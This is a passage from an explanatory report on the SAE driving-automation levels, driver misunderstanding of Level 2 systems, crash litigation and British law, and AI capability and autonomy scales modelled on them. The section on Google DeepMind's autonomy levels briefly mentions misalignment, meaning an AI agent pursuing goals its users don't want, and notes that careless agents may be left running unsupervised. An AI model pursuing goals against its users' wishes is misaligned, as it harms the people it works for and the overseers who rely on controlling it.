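| The same question | No | 5, full driving automation | Nothing |

The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver may not be steering or using the pedals but is still driving, because they have to watch the road and respond to whatever the system misses. At Level 3 the person can stop watching and only has to be "receptive". SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. After a Level 3 system sounds its alert, it keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready to take over. The person must also act without an alert if something obvious goes wrong, such as a burst tyre pulling the car to the left.

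A Level 4 car may sound an alert too, for instance when the motorway is about to end, but a sleeping passenger can safely miss it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that a person may have to drive to maintain safety at Level 3, but only to reach the destination at Level 4.

SAE doesn't require even a Level 5 system to drive in conditions that a typical driver couldn't get through, such as a flood or a white-out snowstorm. The system may pull over and wait.

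### Classifying four systems

Adaptive cruise control continuously adjusts a car's speed to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead, but it does not steer, so it is a Level 1 system. The driver steers, watches the road and brakes if the system lets the gap shrink on a bend.

BASt's motorway assistant steers and controls speed at the same time, which takes it past the second question. It is at Level 2 because its maker relies on the driver to notice whatever it fails to detect. The driver must keep watching even after the assistant has gone an hour without a mistake.

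One example of a Level 3 system is a traffic-jam system that does all the driving on a motorway in dense, slow traffic. It responds to cars that cut in as well as to the one in front, so its user can read a book. When it reaches a crash scene it cannot get past, it alerts the user, who steers around the wreck. It is at Level 3 because it needs a person for at least some of its fallback. It would still be at Level 3 if it could pull over by itself whenever there was a clear hard shoulder, since SAE requires a Level 4 system to manage the fallback every time.

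Finally, a shuttle might carry people round a campus at 20 km/h, always in the same lane, with barriers to keep other traffic out. It steers, controls its speed and stops for anything in its way. If a sensor fails, a backup stops the shuttle and it calls the operator. The shuttle does all the driving and all the fallback, so the people inside are passengers, but it does so only on that route, which puts it at Level 4.

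The shuttle is two levels above the motorway assistant but may be much worse at driving. The assistant has to follow curves at high speed and adjust to vehicles that merge in front of it. The shuttle might fail within a minute on a motorway, but its builders have removed most of what makes driving hard. SAE similarly notes that airport shuttles have run without drivers on enclosed courses for decades, and that a Level 3 system for open roads, with mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more capable technology than these Level 4 vehicles.

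Low speed also makes the fallback easier, as Gasser and colleagues had pointed out, because a slow vehicle is already close to a standstill. A vehicle's braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. With gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops from 20 km/h in about 5 metres and 2 seconds. A car at 130 km/h needs about 217 metres and 12 seconds, during which it still has to stay in its lane and avoid other traffic. A shuttle that can do little more than brake may therefore have an adequate fallback, while a motorway car needs working sensors and steering until it stops.

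A company can reach Level 4 by building a better driving system or by choosing an easier place to drive. SAE's committee acknowledged that the division of work and the driving conditions are independent, and wrote that its taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity. For accuracy, the committee asks people describing a system at Levels 1 to 4 to give its operational design domain along with its level. "Level 4" alone could mean a car that parks itself, a taxi service in one city or the campus shuttle.

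### How a system gets its level

SAE applies a level to a feature, meaning one function of a driving system, and only while that feature is on. A single car might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, all running on much of the same hardware. When the owner drives with all of them off, the car is at Level 0. A passenger on the motorway who knew only that it was "a Level 4 car" could not tell whether the driver had to watch the road. NHTSA's scale had encouraged this mistake by assigning levels to vehicles.

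The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. Section 8 of J3016 explains that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. For example, an observer could ride in a car for a month without learning whether its maker relies on the driver to spot debris on the road.

An emergency stop may not show whether a car is Level 3 or Level 4. Some Level 3 cars have a separate emergency function that stops them in their lane if the user ignores an alert to take over. SAE does not count this as the system's fallback, because it happens only after the user has failed to act. A Level 4 system might stop in the same lane as its planned fallback. The two stops can look identical from outside, but only the Level 3 user was supposed to take over.

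The level reflects design intent, so poor performance does not automatically change it. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it fails on a particular road, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still expected to take over. This is sensible for someone in the driver's seat, whose duty to stay ready should not lapse because they neglected it or because the software made one mistake.

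The rule is harder to defend for prototypes. SAE considers it wrong to classify a feature designed for Level 4 as Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it on public roads. But the test driver watches the road and intervenes when necessary, as a Level 2 driver does. Level 2 therefore better describes how the driver and the system divide the work during the test, while "Level 4" describes the product the company intends to sell.

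Although a car's level reflects design intent, its manufacturer cannot choose the level freely. SAE classifies even a driverless car as Level 3 if it occasionally relies on a person in a control room to perform its fallback. Remote advice does not change the level. For example, a Level 4 car might stop in front of a large object, and a remote assistant might see through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The car remains at Level 4 because it still does all the driving. To check a company's label, an outsider would need to know what its remote staff do and what the car does when they are unavailable.

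SAE bases the person's role on the manufacturer's instructions to the user as well as the system's design. A cautious company could apparently sell software that can handle a stretch of motorway alone as Level 2 by requiring the driver to supervise it. The standard does not rule this out, because SAE describes each level's requirements as minimum rather than maximum capabilities.

### Whether the levels form a ranking

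Section 8.3 of J3016 describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", which in statistics means that the numbers are labels, like those on bus routes, and not a ranking. According to SAE International, the numbering implies no hierarchy of merit, technological sophistication or order of deployment, and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 or Level 3. The committee also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5. If a traffic-jam system can pull over by itself nine times out of ten, calling it "Level 3.9" would hide the fact that it still needs a person for the tenth, so its user cannot go to sleep.

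SAE is right that the levels don't rank merit or sophistication, as the shuttle shows, but calling them "nominal" goes too far. Unlike bus routes 2 and 3, levels 2 and 3 could not exchange numbers without losing information, because each level from 1 to 4 gives the system everything it had at the level below and adds another part of the driving or the fallback. Elsewhere in Section 8, the committee describes its distinctions as providing "a step-wise progression through the levels". It would be more accurate to call the scale an ordinal ranking of how much of the work the system takes over, which doesn't measure how well the system drives. Names such as "partial", "high" and "full" make this limit easy to forget, as does the habit of reading a larger number as a better score.

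### How much capability the scale contains

Manufacturers assign J3016 levels without a test, but the scale is still related to capability, unlike the ten-level scale from 1978. SAE defines the systems at Levels 3 to 5 as hardware and software "capable of performing the entire" driving task on a sustained basis. A system that cannot recognise a red light could not meet that definition on city streets, whatever its maker told the driver to do.

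SAE requires a Level 3 feature, but not a Level 2 feature, to detect when it is about to reach its limits, alert the user in time and prevent anyone from switching it on outside its domain. A Level 4 system must also be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help.

Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in capability. Everyone in the car is a passenger at both levels, but a Level 5 system can handle a wider range of conditions. A scale based only on the division of work would not need a separate Level 5, and the German scale did not have one. SAE's treatment of borders supports this reading. A system that can drive on every road in the United States can count as Level 5 even if the law keeps it out of Canada and Mexico, because the restriction does not come from a lack of ability.

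J3016 specifies the minimum functions a system must perform at each level, but not how well it must perform them. Two shuttles on identical routes could both be at Level 4 even if one brakes so late that it hits a barrier every month. The level depends on what the manufacturer knows and intends, and no one has to demonstrate that a system meets the minimum before using the label. "Level 4" therefore means that the manufacturer designed the system to drive and stop safely without help in certain conditions. To learn whether it does, a buyer needs crash records, test results or other evidence of its performance in those conditions.

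SAE presents J3016 as a classification with no performance requirements, so a regulator who wants a minimum standard of driving must write one separately. China did so in August 2026. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the new rules use Levels 3 and 4 to define which systems they cover, and require those systems to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. When the rules take effect in July 2027, manufacturers will have to support their claims with simulations, closed-track tests and road tests.

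## 2016 to 2026: how drivers, carmakers and courts read the driving levels

Few drivers have read J3016, and many never see a level number. Drivers learn what a driver-assistance system does from its name, its advertisements, the dashboard symbols and their own driving. Researchers have therefore mostly studied how drivers interpret the names and the cars.

### What drivers believe about Level 2 systems

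In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers across the country by telephone about the names of five Level 2 systems then on sale (Teoh, *What's in a name?*, 2020). Each person heard two of the names, without the make of car or any description, and judged which activities would be safe while the system was on. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those who heard "Autopilot", Tesla's name, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while no other name exceeded 33%. Six per cent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

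One of the other names was Super Cruise, a Cadillac system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods while a camera checks where they are looking. Tesla told Autopilot drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel. The respondents therefore mixed up the two systems, an easy mistake to make when guessing from a name.

AAA, the US motorists' association, found in *What's In A Name?* (2018) that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves. In a later AAA survey, 22% expected such systems to do so "without any supervision" (Automotive Fleet, *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*). The wording had changed, so the lower figure doesn't show that public understanding improved.

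Surveys like these cannot separate the effect of a name from what people have already heard about a brand. An experiment in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) came closer to doing so. Researchers hid the branding on a Cadillac with Super Cruise and trained 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do, and half as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's duties. Both sets of materials were accurate and included all the important safety information.

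Almost everyone in both groups understood that they still had to pay attention to the road. But AAA (2020) reports that 42% of the AutonoDrive group believed the car would act to avoid a vehicle steering into its side, compared with 4% of the DriveAssist group. All the materials stated that it could not. In the AutonoDrive group, 45% said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group. On a 31-mile motorway drive, the AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel more of the time and were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off.

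The drivers in this experiment knew how the work was divided but overestimated the system's capability, and this affected how well they did their own part. Reminding them to watch the road would not have corrected the overestimate. But the researchers changed the name and the emphasis together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the name.

Experience doesn't reliably correct such beliefs. In the same experiment, drivers tended to become more confident after the drive. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of one of three systems, about 200 per system. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users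 of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) describes the same result as comfort with letting the system drive without having to watch the road.

People can feel comfortable breaking rules they know about, such as speed limits. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, and their cars differed in design and advertising, so the gap between 53% and 12% has several possible causes. One is how the steering responds to the driver. A later IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, summarised in Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*, covered some systems that stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections and others that stop steering. Owners of the systems that stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel in some situations.

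In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers overtook traffic in a car whose automatic steering would head towards a motorcyclist without warning. They felt less in control when the steering resisted them and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they already wanted to go. The participants were young and came from one university's community, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

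The newest large survey, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), measured drivers' views of the levels themselves. Its 1,992 respondents in 2025 first watched a video explaining the levels, and the analysis excluded anyone who still reported little understanding. Drivers increasingly preferred Level 2, rated it safe and trusted it, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 47.2% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level 2, and 80.6% at Level 5. These drivers did not assume that a higher level meant a better car. The survey didn't cover what a Level 2 driver may stop doing, so its results cannot update the IIHS figures.

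### A race up the levels

Carmakers treated the levels as a ranking from early on. In August 2016 Ford promised a Level 4 car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. In 2017 Audi presented its A8 as the first production car built for Level 3. Audi never switched the feature on for customers and gave up the plan in 2020. Ford dropped its plan in 2022, closed its robotaxi venture Argo AI and turned to driver assistance.

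Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, expected carmakers to describe this retreat as progress from Level 2 to 3 to 4. On his blog, Safe Autonomy, whose posts include *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he calls it a common mistake to treat the levels as a ladder. Adding lane changes and traffic-light detection to a Level 2 system does not enable it to recognise its own limits, as a Level 3 system must.

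Marketers called Level 2 systems with extra features "Level 2+". The chip maker Nvidia used the label for a driving system in January 2019, and other suppliers took it up, although J3016 does not allow such labels. A "Level 2+" car can do more than an ordinary Level 2 car, but its driver has the same job. The label therefore mixes capability into a scale that describes how the driver and the car divide the work.

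Koopman thinks the driver's job gets harder. Someone supervising a car that only keeps to its lane can brake when the traffic slows. If the car also makes left turns across oncoming traffic, the driver has to guess whether it has detected an approaching lorry, and may find out only once the car starts to move. The better such a car usually drives, the less closely people watch it, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. In 2024 Koopman proposed accepting the term "Level 2+" and defining it as a Level 2 system that can also take the car from one road to another, at junctions or slip roads. Regulators would treat it like Level 3.

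A company can gain from both readings of the scale. In July 2020 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have the basic functionality for Level 5 by the end of the year. That winter a Tesla lawyer told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the company's city-driving software was a Level 2 feature, which kept it outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. The statements were consistent, because one was a forecast and the other described the current product, but customers heard mostly about the forecast. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems.

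Advertising blurs it too. Cadillac's commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. While opening a hearing in March 2026, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. The hearing was about two crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stopped vehicles and killed three people, according to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. The Straits Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that in a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, paid for by the brake maker Brembo, two-thirds thought advertising overstated what such systems can do.

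Researchers as well as drivers have trouble with the scale. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (2022) describes a survey by the research firm J.D. Power in which 4,000 vehicle owners used the same three terms, such as "semi-autonomous", for both Level 2 and Level 3. Streetsblog SF's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), an opinion piece, argued that a similar 2021 survey by J.D. Power, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an education group described the levels so inaccurately in its main question that the answers were almost meaningless.

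### Sorting cars by the driver's duties

Koopman recommends against using SAE levels with consumers and legislators. *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) proposes five modes instead, each of which begins with what the person has to do.

| Mode | The person's duty | Who keeps the driving safe | Liability, in Koopman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drive | The driver | The driver, as in an ordinary car |
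| Supervised | Watch the road and take over at once if needed | The driver | The driver, unless the car does something dangerous that no reasonable driver could correct |
| Automated | Look after everything except driving, such as seat belts, cargo and the aftermath of a crash | The vehicle | The person answers for those other duties but not for driving errors |
| Autonomous | Nothing | The vehicle | There is no human driver to blame |
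| Road testing | Supervise an unfinished system, after special training | The test driver | The organisation running the test |

A car can change modes during a journey but is in only one at a time. A driver who knows the car is in supervised mode knows to keep their phone put away. The road-testing mode also fills a gap in J3016, which classifies a prototype by the product its maker hopes to sell.

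Koopman classifies SAE's Level 3 as "supervised", which many engineers would dispute. Koopman reasons that a person who must react to obvious failures without an alert is still responsible for monitoring, whereas SAE requires only that the person be receptive. The autoevolution article *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels* describes a simpler version of the proposal with four categories: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing.

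Engineers have good reasons to keep the SAE scale, and Koopman presents the modes as a complement to it for public discussion. A single "supervised" category hides that Level 2 and Level 3 systems need different hardware and evidence of safety. The scale is also a shared vocabulary. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, notes that the US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have adopted it. But regulators can manage without it. Koopman points out that the UN rules for automated lane-keeping in traffic jams never mention SAE levels.

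Renaming the levels does not automatically make people understand their duties. *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues) tested this in 2018 with 292 drivers, whose average age was over 60. Some saw SAE's terms and definitions, and others saw a set based on the driver's role, such as "supervised driving". For each system, participants picked which of four tasks they would still perform: controlling speed, steering, monitoring and responding in an emergency. Compared with SAE's terms, the role-based terms produced more correct answers for two of the six types of system, fewer for two, and no clear difference for the other two.

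The average score was 2.77 out of 4, compared with about 2 for ticking boxes at random. The best of the new terms for "conditional self-driving", meaning a car that drives itself only in some places, scored just 1.62. People did best at the two ends of the scale, so the researchers suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". *Driving Automation Definitions* keeps J3016 for specialists but offers a similar rule that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. A two-word scheme still fits Level 3 poorly, because a person may be riding for twenty minutes and then have ten seconds to start driving.

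### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. In SAE's terms the car was a Level 4 prototype, but Vasquez had the duties of a Level 2 driver.

NTSB investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the software identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake for another second,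 because Uber had added a delay to keep false alarms from causing violent stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was in control. The design left emergencies to Vasquez, who was looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

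Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez, whose job was to watch, was the only person convicted of a crime, although the software had been driving and Uber had decided what the software would ignore. Koopman's road-testing mode, which makes the testing organisation responsible for safety, would have put more of the burden on Uber.

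### Benavides v. Tesla

The crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla* involved an ordinary customer driving a finished product. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage by the electric-vehicle site Electrek.

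Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was responsible for watching the road. Tesla argued that he had also overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. But the level did not settle who was at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million.

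The plaintiffs, Benavides's estate and Angulo, maintain that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). They also objected that Autopilot would run on roads it was not designed for. J3016 allows this at Level 2, but a jury can still find a car defective even if it meets the definition of its level.

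Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, so the division of fault could still change. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. Applied to Tesla's $43 million share of that award, the limit would cut its total bill to about $172 million. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness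 (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

British law instead sets out in advance who is responsible for the driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in. The test does not use SAE levels.

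Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a car breaks the speed limit while its authorised feature is on, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, commits no offence. The regulator can instead fine the company, order it to fix the fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Managers can face prosecution if the company hides safety information or gives false information.

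The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car issues a "transition demand", the person has a set period to take over and becomes responsible for the driving again when that period ends. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, a licensed operator must oversee each journey and deal with breakdowns.

The 2024 Act mainly moves criminal and regulatory responsibility. Compensation for victims follows a 2018 law, under which the insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people into thinking an unauthorised system can drive itself. In June 2025 the government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will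 work when a takeover is disputed.

### Automated driving in late 2026

Most automated driving systems that people can buy still need supervision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT are all Level 2 systems. In July 2026 Tesla was seeking approval to offer its system across Europe, and a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed the car's ability to break speed limits.

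Level 3 (conditional) driving is much rarer. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 motorway feature in Germany, California and Nevada, but in January 2026 it left the feature out of its revised S-Class. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited use on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

Driverless cars are available as taxis but not for private purchase. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other US cities, and Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan, China, in 2022. In July 2026 robotaxis were still expanding in the United States. Only 5% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, and 71% would be uncomfortable doing so, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

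The crash records don't match the public's preference for Level 2. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Because companies must report even trivial bumps, the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile by that measure. IIHS researchers found no safety benefit from partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking.

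IIHS's president, David Harkey, is now more favourable to partial automation. In WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), he says that it can have a safety benefit, though he worries about distraction, and that judging robotaxis will take much more data. His caution about robotaxis is compatible with the Waymo result, which covers one company and crashes of all severities. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so comparing death rates takes far more driving than comparing crash rates.

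### From cars to other AI systems

There is strong evidence that people misjudge partially automated cars, but weaker evidence that the SAE numbers are to blame. The AutonoDrive experiment shows that the way a system is described can change how people drive. IIHS tested brand names, and a driver who trusts Autopilot too much may never have heard of Level 2. Seppelt and colleagues found that people also misunderstood terms designed to replace SAE's. The Tempe and Benavides cases show that courts can treat driving, watching and liability as separate questions, but two cases cannot show how often confusion causes crashes.

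Cars are also an unusually simple case. A driver has one task, the manual and traffic laws set out the driver's duties, and a mistake can become obvious within seconds. Someone who reads that a language model has reached "Level 3" may not be using it for anything, so any misunderstanding would affect their opinions or votes more than their reaction time. Testing for this misunderstanding would require a different experiment, in which people read about an AI system's level and then say how capable they think the system is and what work they think a human still does.

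## 2023 to 2025: ladders of AI progress modelled on the driving levels

AI researchers copied the format of the SAE levels. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *Levels of AGI* that a standard set of driving levels had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress, and that a similar scale would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI). They posted the paper in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Their main scale rates how well an AI system performs compared with people, whereas the driving levels mostly describe how a person and a car share the driving. They covered the division of work between people and AI in a separate table.

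### Performance and generality

The main scale rates performance against skilled adults, which for English writing means people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Performance level | Compared with skilled adults | Narrow systems, as rated in 2023 | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
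| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

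A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its rating is the level it reaches on most of them. In September 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at Level 2, but was at Level 1 in mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated it Level 1 overall. They rated AlphaFold, a narrow system that only predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, at Level 5 because it does this better than the world's top scientists.

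The group did not build a test for general systems. They left open which tasks such a test should include and what share a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 900 of 1,000 tasks would be a Level 2 general system if the pass mark were 85%, but would still be at Level 1 if it were 95%.

### Six levels of autonomy

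The second table describes how people and AI work together. Its last column gives the capability level at which Morris and colleagues thought each arrangement was likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1, AI as a tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
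| 2, AI as a consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3, AI as a collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4, AI as an expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does parts of the work | Using AI to advance science | Expert AGI |
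| 5, AI as an agent | The AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

A model that translates as well as an expert, for example, could look up single words for a human translator, translate a letter on request, or answer a company's foreign correspondence without review. A weak model could do only the first of these jobs well. A company with the strong model still has to choose among the three, and Morris and colleagues expect the choice to depend partly on risk. They associate the consultant role with over-trust, for example, and the agent role with misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its users don't want).

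"Levels of AGI" predicts that narrow systems will need higher performance than general ones to be used in the same role. A narrow system probably has to reach Level 3 before people use it as a consultant, but a general system might need only Level 1. General systems perform unevenly across tasks, so one at Level 1 overall may reach Level 2 or 3 on some of them, and people can consult it about those.

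The definition of the autonomy levels also includes capability. Morris and colleagues assume that an agent at Autonomy Level 5 is able to act as people want without continuous oversight and to tell when to consult them. A careless system that a company leaves to run unsupervised has an agent's role but lacks these abilities, so the table has no clear place for one of the riskiest arrangements.

The numbers and names are also easy to confuse. "Expert" is Level 3 for performance but Level 4 for autonomy. The group suggests that a car at SAE Level 5 would probably reach Level 4 or 5 for performance, which means driving better than at least 99% of skilled adults. J3016 doesn't require this, because it sets no standard for how well a car drives.

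People handed over work sooner than the table predicted. It listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", with Exceptional AGI as the expected minimum. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *How AI Is Learning to Stay on the Job* describes users who leave Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, running by itself and return to find significant progress. Programming suits this arrangement because the developer can test the code afterwards, so a less capable system may be good enough.

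### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five levels of progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* compared the levels to schemes for self-driving vehicles and gave their definitions from an OpenAI document.

| Stage | OpenAI's definition | Ability or role? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | An ability, named after a product |
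| 2, Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | An ability |
| 3, Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Mostly a role, worded as an ability |
| 4, Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | An ability, used in a supporting role |
| 5, Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | Both |

One way to sort the stages is to keep the model the same and change only its permissions. If the model's stage changes, that stage depends at least partly on the system's role. The reasoner stage would not change. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a reasoner as able to solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. An examiner could give the model and the person the same problems, and the result would not depend on what anyone later allowed the model to do.

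An agent is different because developers can make one by connecting a model to tools, and can turn it back into a chatbot by disconnecting the tools. The stage isn't purely a role, since the model needs skill to use its tools well. But OpenAI's later definition, which *Defining AI Agents* quotes, reads more like a job description: "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Knowing that a system has reached Stage 3 isn't enough for users to work out their own part in the work or when they must take over. The same survey cites research in which people using agents were uncertain about their part, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

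A higher stage can leave more of the work to people than a lower one. A Stage 4 innovator only has to "aid" invention, so a human may still lead the work. A chemist who asks a model for ideas and tests each one by hand is using a Stage 4 ability at a low automation level. The same chemist might let a Stage 3 agent book flights without asking for approval.

Doing the work of an organisation would take a great deal of ability, but organisations also sign contracts, hire people and answer to courts. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether a system that could write every document a company needs, but had no authority to sign them, would be at Stage 5. It is also unclear why systems should reach the stages in order, since a system could run a small online shop without inventing anything.

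OpenAI told its staff that it was at Stage 1 and close to Stage 2. Goldman noted that no stage was labelled AGI, although OpenAI's licences to Microsoft excluded AGI and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which combines a role and an ability.

Axios remarked that neither OpenAI's nor Google's five levels mention the possibility of AI acting without human direction. This is true of Google DeepMind's performance levels, but Axios overlooked the separate autonomy scale in the same paper.

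### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for agents

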